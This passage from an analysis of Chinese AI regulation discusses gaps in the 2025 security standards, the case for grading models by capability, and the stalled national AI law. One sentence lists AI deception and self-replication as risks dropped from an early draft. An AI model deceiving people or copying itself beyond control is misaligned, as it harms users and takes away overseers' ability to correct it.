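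The borrowed rules provide the least coverage of the risks that depend most on the developer. An early document for the 2025 security standards mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but the published standards left these out. The number of users is a poor measure of such risks, since one user with a sufficiently capable model could do great damage. Regulators would need to grade models by their capabilities instead.

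China could add such duties through a comprehensive AI law, but it seems in no hurry to pass one. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), by Yang Jianjun, Cheng Ying of CAICT and others, discussed the case for a law, and the journal's editors noted continuing disputes over its aims and specific rules. The State Council promised a draft law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but in its 2025 plan it referred only to legislative work on AI's healthy development. Zhang Linghan interpreted the change as a move towards small, targeted rules. Yao Xu of Fudan University recommended "moving fast in small steps" in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). One such step could be to require developers of widely used models to share their test results and known defects with the companies that build on those models.
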